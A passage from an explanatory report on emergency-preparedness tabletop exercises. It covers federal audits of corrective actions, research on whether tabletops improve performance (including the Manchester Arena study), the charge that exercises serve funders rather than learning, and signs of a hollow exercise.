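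The managers gave several reasons. Political interest fades before the reports come out, and funding fades with it. Agencies rarely practise a new procedure enough to trust it, so under stress people go back to the old one. Writing the report can give staff "the sense that we learned lessons". Hardly anyone tests whether a change solved the problem. A chief from Oklahoma City, describing the next major incident after the 1995 bombing there, said, "Turned out we didn't really learn what we thought we had." Staff turnover makes this worse. Eric Holdeman, a former county emergency manager, writes in Government Technology's *No-Fault After-Action Reviews* that many of the players have changed by the next exercise, and the new ones repeat the old mistakes.

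As an example of fast change, the managers said that police tactical teams across the country adopted a new procedure for active shooters within 18 months of the shooting at Columbine High School. Parents everywhere were frightened, the local police admitted that they had handled the shooting wrongly, and an existing police network spread the new procedure to every department. By contrast, the fire service took five years and lost many firefighters before it established rapid intervention teams, though many in the field already knew the teams were necessary. A tabletop seldom attracts public attention, so the pressure to act on its findings has to come from the organisation's own leaders.

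Federal auditors have counted how many corrections agencies make after national-level exercises, which involve many departments and are far larger than a town's tabletop. FEMA recorded 54 corrective actions from one of them, Top Officials 4, and worked ten into the 2009 exercise, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2010). A later, harsher audit, *FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (DHS OIG, 2012), found that FEMA had not given clear guidance on tracking its corrective actions or deciding which to complete first. Fewer than 40 per cent of the actions were complete, according to a summary of the audit in House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *FEMA National Level Exercises Lessons Not Realized* (2012). The auditors recommended validating completed actions through exercises or real events.

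The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported much better figures. GAO's *Emergency Preparedness* (2014) found that by November 2014 five departments had closed 98 of 104 corrective actions from the 2010 national exercise and 73 of 75 from the 2011 exercise, or about 95 per cent overall. They had closed only 63 of 102 actions, or 62 per cent, from Hurricane Sandy, which struck in October 2012. They had had less time to work on these, so the gap does not prove that they neglect lessons from real disasters. A department can also close an action without testing whether it worked, so the high figures need some caution.

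Participants in the 2010 exercise, which simulated a nuclear attack, noted that fire departments across the country, unlike law enforcement agencies, had no common way to communicate with one another. The corrective action was to "examine methods" of connecting them, and DHS still listed it as open in November 2014, two years after Hurricane Sandy. This does not show that the gap harmed the response to Sandy. But the action had no clear endpoint, and DHS could have closed it at any time by writing a memo, even if the departments remained unconnected.

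Another finding from the same exercise can be traced to a formal Department of Defense instruction. Senior leaders had debated at length how to bring National Guard troops under federal control and release them again. The corrective action called only for a roundtable, a step as modest as Central City's seminar, but the department held working sessions from June 2011 to July 2013 and then issued the instruction, which covers using the Guard to support civilian authorities in disasters. Only another exercise or a disaster could show whether it shortens the debate.

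FEMA has had trouble keeping a complete record of corrective actions. GAO found that, apart from DHS, only the health department had updated its actions in FEMA's tracking database, and FEMA had no power to make the others do so. FEMA had completed its own after-action reviews for only 29 per cent of the disasters from 2017 to 2019 and had no formal way of tracking the corrections, according to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020). FEMA launched a new tracking system in June 2022, and GAO closed its recommendation.

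That system is FEMA's official record for major declared disasters, but how well it serves exercises is less clear. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might examine whether FEMA's reforms adequately capture lessons from future exercises, according to the political news platform Legis1. Outsiders cannot easily check. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* notes that the government does not publish reports on the results.

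## Whether tabletops work, and how they become paperwork

Central City's leaders might reasonably ask what they gained by having 24 people spend half a day on the exercise. Researchers often use the Kirkpatrick model to answer such questions. It divides the outcomes of training into four levels: how participants reacted, what they learned, how they behaved later, and what changed for the organisation.

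### What researchers have measured

*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, October 2026) used these levels to classify 13 studies of tabletops about the early stages of a mass-casualty response. It added a level for performance within the exercise, such as how accurately players sorted casualties by urgency. A study could count at several levels. The Central City examples are invented.

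| Outcome | Studies that measured it, out of 13 | In Central City |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 10 | Players rate the session 4 out of 5 |
| Learning | 10 | The duty officer can name the deputy who may approve an alert |
| Performance within the exercise | 8 | At the table, she finds the right passage of the annex within a minute |
| Later behaviour | 2 | In a real spill, she calls the deputy after three minutes |
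| Organisational results | 3 | The city amends the annex, and residents get warnings sooner |

These figures show what researchers looked at, not whether it improved. Only one study tested participants again later, after a week. One of the two studies of behaviour followed docters after a postgraduate course in Sweden and reported that some had taken on roles such as preparedness coordinator, which is weak evidence of how they would handle a disaster. The other concerned the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017. Prashanth and colleagues point out that disasters are rare and hard to link to a single training session, so the lack of evidence about behaviour does not mean that tabletops fail.

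The quality of the research is also a problem. Only six of the 15 studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria, and only two met them all. Many left out how the data were analysed or what part the researchers played in the exercise. The researchers' role matters because several of the studies rely on the reflections of people who designed the exercise. A low score can reflect a poor write-up of a good exercise, but readers can't tell when it does.

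Prashanth and colleagues also complain that HSEEP treats tabletops as one type. They distinguish three types, in which individuals rehearse a fixed procedure, a team practises decisions, or organisations test how well they coordinate. An evaluator can score how accurately people follow a fixed procedure, whereas a test of coordination should lead to changes in plans and agreements. Central City's session on delegation is mostly a test of coordination, so we can learn little about it from a study of students practising triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency.

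The complaint is fair, though FEMA's advice to evaluate each exercise against its own objectives already leads planners towards different measures. The three types are also provisional, because Prashanth and colleagues derived them from the same 13 studies and defined them partly by the outcomes those studies measured.

### A randomised trial and a real attack

*A comparison of SIEVE, SORT, and START triage training effectiveness* (Chumvanichaya, Yuksen and colleagues, 2025) is the only randomised trial among the 13. It compared a tabletop with virtual reality for training 83 paramedic students in Bangkok. All the students heard a 20-minute lecture on triage. Then 41 did a 40-minute tabletop in groups of four, while the other 42 spent 10 minutes learning to use a virtual-reality system and 30 minutes practising in it on their own. On a 20-question test, the average score rose from 12.5 to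 16.0 in the tabletop group and from 12.2 to 16.4 in the virtual-reality group. These averages are sums of the four published sub-scores.

A week later, each student assessed ten actors posing as casualties, using three triage methods. The virtual-reality group did better on SORT, which requires measurements such as blood pressure, averaging 14.39 points against 12.10. The groups did not differ significantly on SIEVE or START, which are simpler.

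The trial cannot show whether a tabletop is better than nothing, because every student received some training beyond the lecture. The tabletop group's higher test score may be due in large part to the lecture, or to seeing the same questions twice in a different order. The researchers also did not hide from the examiners which training each student had received. The SORT result does fit FEMA's rule for choosing a format, since the students who practised the assessment later performed it better than those who had talked it through.

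The Manchester study is more relevant to what a city wants to know. On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment. Two months earlier, the region's health services had held two exercises using a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders, with about 400 imaginary casualties. Exercise Socrates, held a week later, was operations-based. Staff managed 187 simulated casualties in real time after an imagined bombing and gun attack at the airport.

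Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017, 79 of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. Prashanth and colleagues count this as a study of a tabletop, but they list the Socrates scenario for it. Most of the evidence also comes from Socrates. Of the 36 survey respondents who had taken part in an exercise, 20 had attended only Socrates, five only Elsa, eight both, and three an exercise in London.

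The respondents themselves credited the operations-based exercise much more often. Of the 28 who had attended it (Socrates), 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended the tabletop (Elsa). Three of those five had also attended Socrates, so only two people credited the tabletop without having been at both.

Skryabina and colleagues also compared the 36 with 50 respondents who had attended neither exercise. The groups differed on only one of 18 measures, how well their own training had prepared them (3.61 against 3.06). They gave similar ratings to their own performance (4.06 against 3.94) and to their organisation's command and coordination (4.33 against 4.30). The groups may have differed from the start, because staff were not assigned to the exercises at random and people chose whether to answer the survey. But staff who had attended an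 exercise guided colleagues who had not, which would have narrowed any gap between them.

The interviews are more persuasive because they describe particular decisions. One clinician had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and did so on the night. Another said that commanders would not have used the new distribution plan, which was still in development, without the confidence they had gained from Socrates.

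Skryabina and colleagues' findings are based on what people said about themselves, so "strong objective evidence" is too generous a description. Three of the five authors also worked in Public Health England's emergency response department when the exercises took place, though not on the teams that delivered them. Self-assessment still has some value. *Evaluation of emergency preparedness exercises*, a separate paper by Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), cites a warning that participants tend to judge themselves too favorably, but also studies in which they agreed with outside observers and one in which they were harsher.

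### The charge that exercises serve the funder

Some critics think that many organisations hold exercises for reasons other than learning. They argue that a funder can read a report but cannot easily see whether a town is prepared, so the town concentrates on producing a good report. The safest way to get one is to choose objectives that the players are bound to meet.

Nitin Natarajan (2017), a consultant and former federal official, made much of this case in the preparedness journal DomPrep. He wrote that grant and regulatory requirements force agencies into a "check the box" mindset, and that some officials are so afraid of "failing" an exercise that they will not push their systems to the limit. In *Crisis exercises*, an undated paper on crisis exercises in general, Rouse and Parker say that exercises too often stay within what an organisation can already do, so that success is "virtually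 guaranteed". All three work in the field and have seen many exercises, but they have an interest in better and more ambitious ones, and none of them gives figures for how often these problems occur.

Funders have relied on documents. DHS once defined "HSEEP compliance" by four requirements, listed in HSEEP's *Terminology, Methodology, and Compliance Guidelines*. An organisation had to hold an annual planning workshop and maintain a multi-year plan, run its exercises according to the HSEEP volumes, submit a report in the prescribed format, finished within 60 days of each exercise, and track and implement its corrective actions. An official could check nearly all of this from documents, and only the corrective actions required looking at what had changed. A town could have met the other three requirements with an exercise too easy to fail.

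In its *National Exercise Program Assessment*, begun in 2005 and updated with later figures, the White House budget office advised changing one performance measure to focus on whether exercises achieved their aims, "not just the quality of after action reports". Programme officials also tried to look beyond the reports by tracking how well jurisdictions performed and how many corrections they made.

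It is less clear that recipients gave funders what they wanted. DHS measured the use of HSEEP by the share of after-action reports that analysed its critical tasks. That share was 33 per cent in 2005, against a target of 70, and 60 per cent in 2006, against a target of 90. In 2007 it fell to 43 per cent. Many recipients evidently did the paperwork poorly or left out the analysis, which takes the most thought. This looks more like minimal effort than careful management of appearances.

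The same assessment has better evidence that a well-received exercise may change little. Each year from 2004 to 2007, participants' average satisfaction was between 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5, while jurisdictions implemented 13, 7, 41 and 12 per cent of the action items from their reports. The implementation rate varied too much to show a trend, but it stayed below half throughout.

Only 40 per cent of jurisdictions performed acceptably on the critical tasks in 2005, and 35 per cent in 2006. Nearly all should have performed well if planners always chose objectives they would meet. But the federal government had written those tasks and approved the scenarios, so planners had limited room to make the exercises easy. They have more room now that FEMA expects organisations to set their own targets. A proper test would count how often organisations miss objectives they wrote themselves.

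Research on exercises held for accountability might settle the matter, but there is little of it. Chambers and colleagues found few exercises meant to demonstrate compliance with a standard. Their example is a series of functional exercises, not tabletops, for rural command centres. Comparing agencies fairly would require the same measures everywhere and enough trained evaluators to find the causes of failures. It would also require the players' opinions of the exercise itself, because a badly designed exercise can make a capable agency look weak.

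Grants cannot be the whole explanation. Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises*, interviewed 23 health managers in Iran, who work under a quite different system. One said that managers attended "only to have our names on the participants' list". Another described good exercises that exposed real weaknesses, but staff ignored the findings and ran the same exercise the following year. The managers blamed leaders who did not value exercises, political appointments and constant turnover. If leaders mainly want to be seen holding an exercise, abolishing the report will not make them more interested in the results.

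### What the requirements cost and what they buy

FEMA has already dropped some of its old rules. In the 2012 fact sheet that proposed dropping the two categories of exercise, FEMA promised "flexibility rather than compliance" and replaced the standard deadline for reports with whatever deadline the sponsor or the grant terms set. This helps a town that pays for its own exercise, but a grant can still impose a deadline and a form.

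The forms are fairly cheap. In its June 2026 notice in the Federal Register, FEMA put their cost to state, local and tribal governments at $1,281,412 a year, or about $2,700 for each of the 471 submissions. The average of 31 hours covers three different forms (the after-action report with its improvement plan, a multi-year preparedness plan, and a request for federal support with an exercise), so it doesn't show how long a single report takes. The tabletops that the federal government supported directly in 2006 cost an average of $66,744 each. A town that holds an undemanding exercise to get an easy report wastes far more money on the exercise than on the forms.

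Defenders of a common format say it lets agencies exercise together and compare results over time. The first benefit is plausible because a county evaluator can join a tabletop in Central City and know what the form is for. Comparing results has proved harder. The federal programme that preceded HSEEP produced "highly inconsistent" reports, according to the White House assessment, and DHS designed HSEEP partly to fix this. Yet two-thirds of the reports in 2005 still lacked the analysis needed to compare them. The share of jurisdictions performing acceptably doubled between 2004 and 2005, which could mean better preparedness or a different set of jurisdictions.

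FEMA encourages users to adapt the method, which is a good answer to the criticism that HSEEP itself requires box-ticking. But a town can also use that freedom to set itself an easy target.

The best argument for requirements is that some organisations would otherwise not exercise at all. Riecker argues in *Cutting Grant Funds Cuts National Practices* that compliance with grant rules has long supported national standards, and he expects cuts in preparedness funding to do significant harm until state and local governments can adjust their budgets. He does not measure how many exercises would disappear, but some probably would. One of the Iranian managers said that officials spent money set aside for an exercise on the health system's debts. Required exercises can also be useful. NHS England requires hospitals to hold a tabletop every year and a major live exercise every three years, and the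 staff in Manchester still learned things they could use.

### Signs of a hollow exercise

The most useful check is whether any plausible answer from the players would have counted as failure. If Central City's evaluators would have accepted "we'd ask the county", "we'd ask the deputy mayor" and "we'd wait for the director" equally, the players could not have missed the objective. Planners can prevent this by writing down beforehand two or three answers that a competent person might give but that would miss the objective. If they can't think of any, they should rewrite the objective. FEMA's *Basic Principles for Effective Training and Exercises* recommends "a no failure environment", which should protect the players but still allow the exercise to expose faults in the plan.

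An exercise is also suspect if everyone in the scenario answers the phone, all the equipment works and the group finishes on time with nothing left to settle. Rouse and Parker would replace such scenarios with a credible worst case based on research into real incidents. Jackson and McKay (2011), in *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, suggest identifying how a response could break down and designing the exercise around those failures, so that the results also apply to other kinds of incidents. Central City's unreachable director is an example, because her absence would delay a flood warning as much as a chemical one.

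Some planners go further and make sure that something fails. Colonel Gene Pino, who directed exercises for the North American Aerospace Defense Command and US Northern Command, had his staff build failure into parts of their scenarios so that players could work out solutions, according to *Exercise Planners* (Schilter-Lowe, 2004). But Natarajan warns that players who face an unwinnable scenario get frustrated and give up, so the Central City scenario should probably leave the deputy mayor available.

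A tabletop was at best a briefing if nobody who signed in could have made the decisions under discussion. Planners should write next to each question the job title of the person with authority to answer it, and postpone that module if neither that person nor a deputy can come.

A report probably contains little of value if someone could have written it before the exercise. The day before the exercise, the director can write down the findings she expects, then compare them with the draft report. Central City's planners would have predicted that the annex names no deputy, but not that three people at one table would each name a different approver. If the draft contains no surprises, she should check the evaluators' notes for any that were left out. If the notes contain none either, the next exercise needs harder questions.

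Another warning sign is a scenario that returns every year with only the date changed. Repeating a scenario is useful when it shows whether a correction worked, so planners should start from the last improvement plan and write at least one question for each action the city has marked complete.

Finally, an organisation may have only feedback forms as evidence that an exercise succeeded. Prashanth and colleagues suggest following up with short decision problems or a repeat of the scenario. Three months after the tabletop, Central City could send each duty officer a one-paragraph description of a spill, say that the director is on a plane, and ask who may approve the alert. Each officer would need about five minutes to answer, and the city would learn whether they remember who has that authority.
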